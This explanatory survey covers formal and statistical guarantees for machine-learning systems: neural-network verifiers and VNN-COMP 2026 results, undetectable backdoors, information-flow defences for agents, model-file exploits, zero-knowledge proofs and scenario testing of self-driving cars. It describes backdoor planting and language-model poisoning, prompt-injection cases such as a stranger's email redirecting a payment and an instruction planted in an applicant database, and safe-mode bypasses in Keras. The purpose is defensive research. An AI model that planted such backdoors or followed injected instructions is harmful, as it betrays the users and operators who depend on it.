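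An ACAS Xu aircraft network has 300 units and could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ such cases, but many of the splits are unnecessary. *Reluplex* reports proofs about these networks, which were about ten times as large as any that earlier tools could analyse. In 2019, many of the same researchers released Marabou, which replaced Reluplex and handles more kinds of network.

### Keeping track of where a number came from

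*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) presents ReluVal, which returns to intervals but tracks how each unit depends on the original inputs. For each unit, ReluVal computes two formulas in terms of those inputs, one for the lower bound and one for the upper, working layer by layer, as *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes. When x lies between 0 and 1, both formulas for each unit are x, so the subtraction gives x − x = 0 and ReluVal needs no splits.

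When x may be negative, no single linear formula describes a unit's output, so ReluVal uses the plain range from 0 to 1, and the bounds on y are again −1 and 1. Splitting the input range at x = 0 fixes this, because both units are off on one side of the split and active on the other. ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than the solver-based tools of the time. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the method is also easy to run on many processors at once.

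AI2, by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, uses abstract interpretation, a general theory of how to run a program on a whole set of values at once. The simplest sets to use are boxes. AI2 can also use zonotopes, shapes with slanted sides that can represent two numbers rising and falling together. Zonotopes fit the true set of values more closely than boxes but take longer to compute. AI2 appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2018, and ReluVal at the USENIX Security Symposium the same year.

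The strongest current verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, encloses each unit between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1,

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(x) ≥ αx,

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Applying the upper line to the first unit and the lower line to the one that the network subtracts gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = 0.5 + (0.5 − α)x.

If α is 0 or 1, the right-hand side can reach 1, which is no better than plain intervals. If α is 0.5, the x disappears and the bound is exactly 0.5, so the tool proves the property without a split. In a real network, the tool adjusts α for many units together, using the same kind of optimisation that trains networks. The "beta" refers to a way of including splits in the calculation. Once a split restricts x to x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0, the bound in this example falls to 0.

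The rest is a loop of bounding and splitting, much like that of Boetius and colleagues but without the probabilities. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams took part. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in total, up from the 16 benchmarks listed a year earlier in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Each problem consists of a network, a property and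 a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero.

The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on some benchmarks show how much their difficulty varies.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
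| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | up to 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
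| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu problems are largely the same ones that made Reluplex well known. Reluplex's original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within the time limit of about two minutes per problem.

The sentence-classification benchmark raises the overall figure from 91% to 94%. It supplies almost a third of the problems and uses the smallest networks in the table. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on a network from industry, because the benchmarks' proposers choose the problems and some remove the easy ones in advance.

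The largest network in the competition has far more parameters than the few million that Dolcetti and colleagues gave as the maximum. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them slightly. When the changes are small enough, most units are either always on or always off across the allowed inputs, and even a huge network behaves almost like a linear formula. Other problems are hard because of their structure. One benchmark translates 100 logical formulas into networks, so that each network can produce a certain output exactly when its formula has a solution. No known method solves all such formulas quickly, so a verifier shouldn't be expected to be fast on every network.

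Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are also hard to verify because they multiply together quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines fit such products less well. The networks in the vision-transformer benchmark have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Current language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, making them more than a thousand times as large as the largest network in the competition and more than a million times as large as these transformers.

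*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts to close part of that gap for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method checks whether the model's most likely next word-piece stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change very slightly. At the main size of change reported, it confirmed this for 20 of 50 samples. But the bounds are not a proof, because they include a safety multiplier of 2 that was chosen because it removed the unsound results a smaller multiplier had produced in tests.

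The competition's organisers confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable check for a claimed proof. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so the results do not show whether ACT's extra proofs are valid. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. None of its answers counted as wrong, whereas one of the winner's did. Ladner and colleagues suggest that the competition could eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. This would reduce the need to trust the tools, including their handling of rounding errors.

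### Stable is not the same as safe

Most of the image problems in the competition test local robustness, which a network can have even when its answer is wrong. The result also holds only near the images that the engineer picked. A car's camera will almost never record one of those images again, or even an image that differs from one by only a few brightness steps at each pixel.

The regions are often tiny. One benchmark for an indoor robot's camera includes camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees. Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, which allows larger regions, but this lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. If every colour value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255, the more provable of two networks classifies 84% of unaltered test images correctly,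 and alpha-beta-CROWN can prove that the answer is both correct and stable for 66%. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57% and 35%.

The sentence-classification benchmark comes closer to the behaviour of a chatbot. One of its two networks must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that model. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of each sentence and found the smallest box containing the resulting points. A proof for that box covers every rewording they generated, but a user's new wording may fall outside it. Counterexamples are also hard to interpret, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence.

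Some problems require proving more than stability. The cersyve benchmark covers nine control tasks and tests whether a safety condition holds in every state within given limits and keeps holding as the system moves. The winner settled all twelve of the benchmark's problems, six with proofs and six with counterexamples. These systems have two to six state variables, and their safety conditions and equations of motion could be written down. For a language model, by contrast, a proof that its next word stays the same under a tiny disturbance would not show whether the word was part of a harmful answer, because nobody has a formal definition of harmful answers.

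### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

Better tools may ease some of these limits, but they would not overturn one result from cryptography. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone who knows its secret change a model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan model. The model passes every accuracy test the bank runs. The firm then sells applicants advice on changing a few digits of their applications so that the model approves them.

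They prove two results about such a firm. The first applies to any model but assumes that the bank can only submit inputs and look at the answers. If secure digital signatures exist, the firm can add a backdoor such that nobody without its secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. In the second result, the bank sees everything, including the weights and the training data, and still cannot tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The firm runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. This result covers only two simple kinds of model, those built from random wave-like features and ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including some on which modern encryption relies.

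The second result limits what efficient verifiers can certify. Suppose that an honest training method reliably produced robust models, and that someone could plant a backdoor of this kind in them. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that no efficient test could then tell the backdoored models from the robust ones, even though a small change to any input could flip a backdoored model's answer. A sound verifier cannot certify the backdoored models. If it is also efficient, it must fail to certify nearly all the honest ones too, because otherwise its verdicts would reveal which models had the backdoor.

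Here, "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A complete verifier with unlimited time could still find the altered inputs. Successful proofs also remain valid, so if a sound verifier shows that a model's answer is stable throughout a region, no backdoor can change the answer within that region. For deep networks trained in the usual way, Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether anyone can hide a backdoor from an inspector who sees the weights.

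Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only tamper with training data is in a weaker position. If the rule for triggering the backdoor reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples, the training process must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could therefore learn it by running the same process. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the reconstruction of the rule both succeeded when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was not. The argument assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and finding those may be the hardest part.

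Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a defender can sometimes provably remove a backdoor without detecting it. The defense uses ideas related to random self-reducibility, which means working out the answer to one question from the answers to random ones. Suppose the correct charge for a delivery is always 3 pounds per kilogram, and someone has planted a wrong answer in the model for parcels of exactly 17 kilograms. The user picks a random weight, say 40, and asks the model for the charges at 40 and 57 (40 + 17) kilograms. The answers are 120 and 171, so the user gets the correct charge for 17 kilograms, 51, by subtracting, without giving the model the input that triggers the backdoor.

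This defence needs no access to the model's weights, but it works only if the correct answers follow a known pattern. Delivery charges may follow one, but no known pattern would let an engineer work out whether an image contains a pedestrian from the answers for other, random images.

Adding random noise to every input is less demanding, but the defender has to know roughly how large a change the backdoor uses, and an attacker who knows the defence can prepare for it. Training the model a little further may not help either, because signature-based backdoors can survive it. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider making the firm prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm with random numbers it did not choose. Such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training, and it suits a bank that only rents computers better than one that relies on the firm to decide how to train the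 model.

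## Guarantees about data flow and model identity

Some security methods give guarantees about systems whose models are too large to analyse, because the guarantees don't depend on what the models have learned. Information-flow control limits what a model's output can affect, and signatures, attestation and cryptographic proofs can show which model produced that output.

### Blocking a payment without judging the email

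An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email or make payments. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a contest with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which every model followed some of the hidden instructions. The success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

Suppose a user writes, "My plumber, Ana, has emailed her bill. Please pay it." The user's address book lists Ana's bank account as 111. A stranger has also sent an email claiming that Ana's new account is 999, and the model treats this claim as true.

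Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft system that can block such a payment with labels. The user's request and the address book get the label T, for trusted, and incoming email gets U, for untrusted. Anything that depends on several pieces of data takes the least trusted of their labels. The payment tool has a policy,

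label(decision to pay) ⊔ label(recipient) = T,

where ⊔ means "the less trusted of the two". The number 999 came from an email, so its label is U and the policy blocks the payment. A more persuasive email would not help the stranger, because nothing the model outputs can change a label. The model can't get round the policy by typing out 999 itself either, since its output takes the label of everything it has read.

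That last rule also blocks honest payments. Once the model has read an email, everything it outputs is untrusted, including the correct account number. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. It stores Ana's bill in a variable, and the planning model sees only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the bill and puts the total in another variable. The planning model can then request

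pay(recipient = 111, amount = total_1).

The policy allows this because only the amount depends on the email. Sometimes the planning model needs information from an email to choose the next step, such as whether the email contains a bill. The second model can then return yes or no, and a policy can accept that answer because one bit can't contain an instruction. The sender can still influence whether Ana gets paid, but can't redirect the payment to someone else.

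Labels can protect secrets too. Each label then lists the people who may read the data, and combined data keeps only the readers that all its sources share. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev another, the agent may send a summary of both only to Ben and Cara. Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. For every sequence of actions g that the agent can take,

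d₁ =ᴸ d₂ implies g(d₁) =ᴸ g(d₂).

Here d₁ and d₂ are two versions of the stored data, and =ᴸ means that they agree on everything public. A given sequence of actions therefore has the same public effects whatever the secrets are. The agent's choice of sequence can still reveal secrets. If it emails a lawyer only when a confidential file mentions a lawsuit, anyone who sees that it sent the email learns about the lawsuit. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action once the agent has read a secret.

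These guarantees hold only if the code attaches labels, tracks them and checks policies correctly. They also assume that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. If a developer labels a shared document as trusted when strangers can edit it, the payment policy no longer protects users.

### CaMeL and the cost in completed tasks

CaMeL, another design from 2025, also separates a planning model from a model that reads untrusted text. Its planning model has to write the whole plan as a Python program before it sees any data. For Ana's bill it might write:

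```
bill  = find_email(sender="Ana")
total = ask_second_model("What is the total?", bill)
pay(recipient=address_book["Ana"], amount=total)
```

An email can change the value of `total`, and in a longer program it could determine which branch of an existing `if` runs, but it cannot add a step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, a term from systems security. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks policies before each tool call.

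Writing the plan first stops many attacks by itself. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) studied the banking part of AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. This part pairs each of 16 tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a step that would never appear in the plan for the user's task. In the other 47, the plan already includes the steps the attack needs, such as a payment, so the policies have to stop it. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 task runs with each of two models, about half as many as with policies off.

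Costa and colleagues measured a similar cost for FIDES on all four parts of AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. They compared it with a basic agent in which one model reads everything.

| System | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
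| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The reported zeros for successful attacks depend partly on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo counted three attacks on FIDES as successful, but the researchers discounted them after inspecting them by hand. One reason for discounting such cases was that the policy allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message without a link.

FIDES did worse than the basic agent on travel because many travel tools are allowed to run on untrusted data anyway, and GPT-4o struggled to work with variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But better planning will not recover every lost task, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

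### Gaps in the tracking

A guarantee about data flow holds only where the tracking reaches. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's tracking misses a leak that computer scientists have known about since the 1970s. A program like this one exploits it:

```
rich  = True
check = True
if balance > 10000: check = False
if check: rich = False
if rich: send_email("stranger", "rich")
```

If the balance is above 10,000, the third line sets `check` to False and marks it as secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` stays True and still counts as public, and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes False and no email goes out. The stranger can therefore tell whether the balance is above 10,000, because CaMeL marks a variable only when the program assigns to it. A planning model that never sees the stranger's text is unlikely to write such a program. But the protection then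 depends on the model not writing one, and the tracking was supposed to remove that dependence.

Another leak comes from ordinary code around CaMeL that retries a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocked a run can depend on a secret, so each retry can answer one yes/no question about it. Twenty answers are enough to find a balance of up to a million pounds to the nearest pound.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents that provably prevents such leaks. They proved that secret data cannot affect the probabilities of public results, except through whether the program finishes, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The theorem applies to the same interpreter that runs the agent. The language also has an explicit command for treating untrusted data as trusted, because many tasks require it. Their agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296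 banking runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the command, the attack fails, but the agent also can't make the payment when the file is genuine.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system that checks an agent's programs before they run. TACIT wraps each secret in a type that only functions without side effects may open, and the compiler rejects any program that tries to send the contents elsewhere. The system is designed to work even if the agent's own model is hostile, but it relies on the compiler, a library of about 1,000 lines, the software that runs the programs and, optionally, a separate local model that may read secrets. In tests without the wrapper, MiniMax M2.5 revealed secrets in response to 8 of 11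 malicious requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to 2. With the wrapper, neither model revealed any in 131 trials, which included injection attacks. The guarantee does not cover leaks through timing or the actions of other programs that the agent starts.

Combining protected agents can also break the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the details to an outside address. The first two agents handled the database text only as data. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as a user's instruction and added the email to its plan. The researchers set no tool-use policies because they wanted to test the plans alone. They also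 proved that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy lacks control-flow integrity as a whole if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and 0.0% with separate channels. Protecting agents individually therefore rarely failed on this benchmark, but because it can fail, it doesn't provide a general guarantee.

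Planning everything in advance also gets harder when an agent operates a desktop computer, because the plan has to cover what might appear on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the plans for such tasks averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls in the most developed version of the system, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo.

### Signed files that run code

Labels control what a model can do, but they do not show which model is running. A digital signature can identify a model file, but it covers only the files the developer signed, so a signature on the weights does not protect the code that prepares the inputs. Anyone who steals the signing key can sign a tampered model.

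A customer who rents a model on someone else's server cannot inspect the model file. Hardware attestation instead relies on a chip that computes a fingerprint of each piece of software as the server loads it. The chip uses a key built in by its manufacturer to sign the fingerprints and a random number that the customer has just chosen. The random number prevents the operator from sending an old report. The customer then compares the fingerprints with those of the approved model and software. This works only if the manufacturer is honest, nobody has extracted the key, and the approved software has no exploitable flaws. Verified operating-system software can help meet the last condition.

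Opening a model file can be dangerous because many formats can carry code as well as weights. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared how five popular machine-learning frameworks and five model-sharing sites handle this risk. They then manually reviewed the code of two tools advertised as loading complete models safely: the "safe mode" of Keras, a deep-learning framework, and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run any code on the computer that loaded it.

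Both tools store a model's structure as JSON, a text format for data that many people consider safe. But a Keras file also names the Python component to use for each layer of the network. When the researchers instead named a function that starts other programs, Keras ran it while building the layer. Keras's developers then restricted these names mainly to Keras's own components, but the researchers bypassed this restriction with an internal Keras function that switches safe mode off. Their third attack used an older file format, for which Keras ignored the safe-mode setting without warning. Skops checked one part of a function's description but used another part to decide what to run. The developers have since fixed all six flaws, though Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones.

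Scanning did not reliably catch these attacks. Of the five sites, only Hugging Face had built-in scanners. With its permission, the researchers uploaded their six exploits several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labeled three "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and one never got a final label because a scanner stalled. The two "Safe" files used the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. Hugging Face also labeled two harmless models containing custom code "Unsafe".

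The researchers also surveyed 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. These 53 rated their comfort with loading a shared Keras model at 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. The number who worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The sample was small and came from social media and direct contacts, but the change was large. A format that permits only a fixed list of mathematical operations is safer but supports fewer models. A file containing only weights is also safer, but the user must get the code for the model's structure elsewhere.

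Signing the weights and the software does not protect the random numbers used in training. Someone who tampers with those numbers could plant the undetectable backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) found machine-learning software that starts its random-number generator from the system time or fixed text, which an attacker may be able to guess. Their tool, RNGGuard, replaces insecure random functions while a program runs, which slows the program moderately.

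### Proving which model gave an answer

Attestation requires trust in a chip and its maker. A zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematics instead. Suppose that a bank wants to keep its loan model secret, and a rejected applicant suspects that it used a different model for her. The bank first publishes a commitment C, a kind of sealed fingerprint of its weights w. It reveals nothing about the weights, and the bank cannot later pass off other weights as the ones behind it. For an applicant with data x, the bank returns its decision y and a proof that it knows values w and r such that

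Commit(w, r) = C and f(w, x) = y.

Here f is the published structure of the network, and r is a random number that keeps the weights w hidden. The applicant can check the proof without learning anything more about w. If the bank used other weights, its chance of producing a proof that passes is negligible, as long as the underlying cryptography is secure.

Checking can be cheaper than repeating the calculation. Most of the arithmetic in a large network is matrix multiplication, and a random test can catch a wrong product. Suppose that someone claims

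(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50),

with semicolons separating the rows. The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiplies the second matrix by them to get 17 and 23. Multiplying the first matrix by this result gives 63 and 143. The claimed product, multiplied by 1 and 2, also gives 63 and 143. If the last entry had been 51, it would have given 63 and 145. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this test takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing the product in the usual way takes 69 billion. The checker in this example sees both matrices. Zero-knowledge systems can combine similar random tests with commitments so that the weights stay hidden.

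Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, because the bank has to express every step as equations between whole numbers. Additions and multiplications are easy to express this way, but a rectified linear unit is harder because it tests whether a number is negative, and the functions inside a transformer are harder still. Developers usually round the weights and intermediate results to make the equations manageable. The proof then applies to the rounded network, whose decisions may occasionally differ from the original's.

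A zero-knowledge proof shows that the bank decided the application using the model it had committed to, but not that the model is fair. If a regulator has already shown that the weights behind C satisfy a fairness rule, the proof also establishes that the model used for this applicant satisfies that rule.

### Answers that come with a proof

A self-proving model tries to convince a checker that its answer is right, whichever model produced it. Suppose that a model claims that 6 is the largest whole number that divides both 84 and 30. It also supplies the equation

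84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both must also divide the equation's left-hand side, so it must divide 6 and cannot be larger than 6. No wrong answer can pass this check, even if the model is malicious.

Other problems need an interactive proof, in which the checker asks random questions. For example, a person can convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and asks which happened. Someone who saw no difference would have about a one in a million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row. In general, the checker must accept any wrong answer with at most a small probability s, whatever the model sends. The model is self-proving to the extent that

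P(the checker accepts its answer) ≥ β

for inputs from a stated distribution. Developers have to estimate β by testing, but the limit s holds for every input. A model with a low β gives many answers that the checker rejects, which makes it less useful but no more likely to mislead anyone.

This guarantee is stronger than average accuracy because it applies to the specific answer the user receives. It requires a precise definition of a correct answer and a way to check answers against it, both of which pedestrian detection lacks.

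Suppose Ana's bill is for £200 and the second model misreads it as £400. The payment goes through because the recipient is trusted and the policy allows an untrusted amount. A £500 limit would not stop it. A signature, an attestation report or a zero-knowledge proof would confirm only that the approved model had made the mistake.

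## Statistical guarantees from sampled scenarios

An engineer can estimate how often a model misreads bills by running it on many of them and counting the mistakes. Labels and signatures don't show this rate. For a braking car, a probabilistic program can supply the tests by sampling scenes. A simulator runs the real detector and controller in each scene, and a monitor records whether the car collided. The engineer can then use the number of collisions to bound the probability of failure.

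This method treats the learned system as a black box, so it works on models far too large for the proofs described earlier. The number of runs needed depends on the strength of the claim, not on the size of the model. However, the bound has a small chance of being wrong, and it holds only if scenes arise as often in reality as in the program.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose that every scene is an independent draw. As in the proof about learning an income threshold, a car that fails in a fraction ε or more of scenes passes n runs in a row with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The engineer chooses n large enough to bring this probability down to an error allowance δ:

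(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε).

To claim a failure probability below 0.1% with 95% confidence, an engineer sets ε to 0.001 and δ to 0.05, and the formula then requires 2,995 runs without a failure. The 95% describes the test procedure. A car that fails in at least 0.1% of scenes would pass all 2,995 runs at most 5% of the time.

If some runs fail, the engineer can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934. When k of n runs fail, the upper bound on the failure probability is the value of p that solves

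Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The left-hand side is the probability of k failures or fewer, so at any higher failure rate, a result this good would occur less than δ of the time. With k = 0, the equation gives the rule above. One failure in 2,995 runs raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. To allow for one failure and still claim 0.1%, the engineer needs about 4,740 runs.

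She has to choose that number in advance. If she checks the bound after every batch and stops as soon as it looks good, a bad car has many chances to pass by luck, and the 95% no longer holds. But a fixed number can be wasteful. In the loan example, confirming that a ratio of 0.83 is above the threshold of 0.8 takes more than seven times as many simulated applicants as showing that 0.71 is below it, and the engineer doesn't know beforehand which case she faces.

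VeriFair, the fairness tool that works from random samples, avoids this problem with an inequality that holds at every sample size at once. It keeps drawing applicants until the whole interval for the ratio lies on one side of the threshold. A cruder method that also avoids the problem is to check only after 1,000 applicants, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, allowing a 2.5% chance of error at the first check and halving the allowance at each later one. The allowances add up to less than 5%, however many checks are made.

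Programmers can also write a statistical claim directly into their code. In 2014, Sampson, Panchekha and colleagues, in *Expressing and Verifying Probabilistic Assertions*, proposed a statement of the form

`passert d < 10, 0.9, 95%`

which requires d to be below 10 in at least 90% of runs, with 95% confidence. In their example, an app adds random noise to a user's location for privacy, and d is the resulting error in miles. An ordinary assertion would fail because the noise occasionally exceeds any limit. Their tool, MAYHAP, extracts the random part of the program, simplifies it with standard facts about probability and samples only if it can't calculate the answer. On average, this was 24 times faster than running the whole program repeatedly. A driving simulator with a neural network inside would leave such a tool little to simplify, so engineers still have to run the simulations.

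### Describing the scenes

Scenic programs state which objects a scene contains and how they relate, and leave the rest to chance. A short example in Scenic's syntax is:

```
junction = Uniform(*network.intersections)
lane     = Uniform(*junction.incomingLanes)
ego      = new Car in lane.centerline
other    = new Car in junction,
           with behavior FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=Range(7, 10))
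require[0.8] (distance to other) < 15
```

`Uniform` picks an item at random from a list, `Range` draws a number, and `ego` is the car under test. A behaviour controls how a road user moves once the simulation starts. The last line is a soft constraint, which requires the two cars to start within 15 metres of each other in at least 80% of scenes. Without the `[0.8]`, it would be a hard constraint, and Scenic would discard every scene that broke it and draw another.

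Constraining scenarios saves simulator time but changes the distribution they are sampled from. *VAST* (Ito and Azumi, 2026) used Scenic to test Autoware, an open-source driving system, at a junction where buildings block the view. It looked for near misses, in which two vehicles crossed the same point less than 2 seconds apart or came within 3 seconds of colliding at their current speeds. When the other car could start anywhere along its lane, 10 of 25 runs produced a near miss. When the Scenic program placed that car near the junction and released it as Autoware's car approached, 20 of 25 did, and the average time to find each near miss fell from 260 to 110 seconds.

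The 40% and 80% figures do not estimate how often Autoware has a near miss in real traffic, because neither program describes real traffic. Comparing two systems under the same program is more reliable. Ito and Azumi found that collisions fell from 78% to 40% of runs when Autoware also received the positions of other road users from a shared digital map. The simulated map data were perfect and arrived without network delays, so a real map would probably help less.

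### Searching for failures

After each run, a monitor checks the drive against the specification. The rule against hitting pedestrians used the temporal-logic operator G, meaning "at every moment". The operator F means "at some moment", so

F[T₁,T₂] (p₀(t) ⊆ R)

requires the car's area p₀ to lie entirely inside the target region R at some time between T₁ and T₂. A monitor can also measure how badly a drive broke a rule. For the rule on keeping a distance D from the vehicle ahead, Chang and colleagues use the largest shortfall, maxₜ (D − d(t)), where d(t) is the actual distance. If D is 10 metres, a drive that never comes closer than 12 metres scores −2, and one that comes within 4 metres scores 6.

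These scores allow falsification, a directed search for failures. A tool such as VerifAI picks values for the scene's parameters, runs the simulation, scores the drive and uses the score to choose the next values. A drive that nearly broke a rule is a hint about where to look. Estimation instead draws every scene from the stated distribution, regardless of earlier results. Falsification is better for finding bugs, but like any directed search, it doesn't yield a failure probability.

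Chang and colleagues ran falsification on 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents. They chose the common scenarios to cover many combinations of manoeuvres and positions, and used a language model to create the near-accidents from Californian collision reports. They tested a hand-written planner and a driver trained through trial and error by reinforcement learning. In common scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the planner broke at least one rule in 77% of runs and the learned driver in 97%. The rules also cover matters such as staying in lane and passenger comfort, so these figures are not crash rates.

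To separate serious failures from minor ones, Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of less important rules. If avoiding a collision outranks three other rules, for example, it has a weight of 8. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, the planner and the learned driver both broke a rule in almost every run, but the planner's average severity was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the learned driver. When the researchers used their ranked rules to choose the better of two drives, the choice agreed with the majority of human judges 81% of the time, compared with 84% for the typical human judge.

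### Combining tests with proofs

If engineers test a car only as a whole, any change to one component invalidates all the results. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, instead give each component a contract, a statement that if certain assumptions hold, the component guarantees a certain behaviour. The evidence for a contract can be a proof, a set of simulations or an assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with probability at least

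p₁ + p₂ − 1,

because in the worst case they never fail in the same scene. The confidence levels multiply, provided that the pieces of evidence are independent.

ScenicProver's first case study is a braking car that measures the distance to the car ahead with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three readings. The study assumes that the radar is accurate when the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. When both are accurate, so is the middle reading, whatever the camera reports. For example, if the radar reads 29.5 metres, the laser 30.4 and the camera 70, the car uses 30.4. Both conditions held in 35% of scenes, so ScenicProver counted those as passes and simulated only the other 65%. The study also assumes, with 99.9% confidence, that the brakes perform as specified at least 99% of the time.

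After eight hours of simulation, the combined evidence showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of scenes. Testing the car as a whole for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%, which the combined method exceeded within 15 minutes. More efficient sampling can't explain this, because 15 minutes of tests give a looser bound than eight hours if the failure rate is the same. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from the assumptions about the components.

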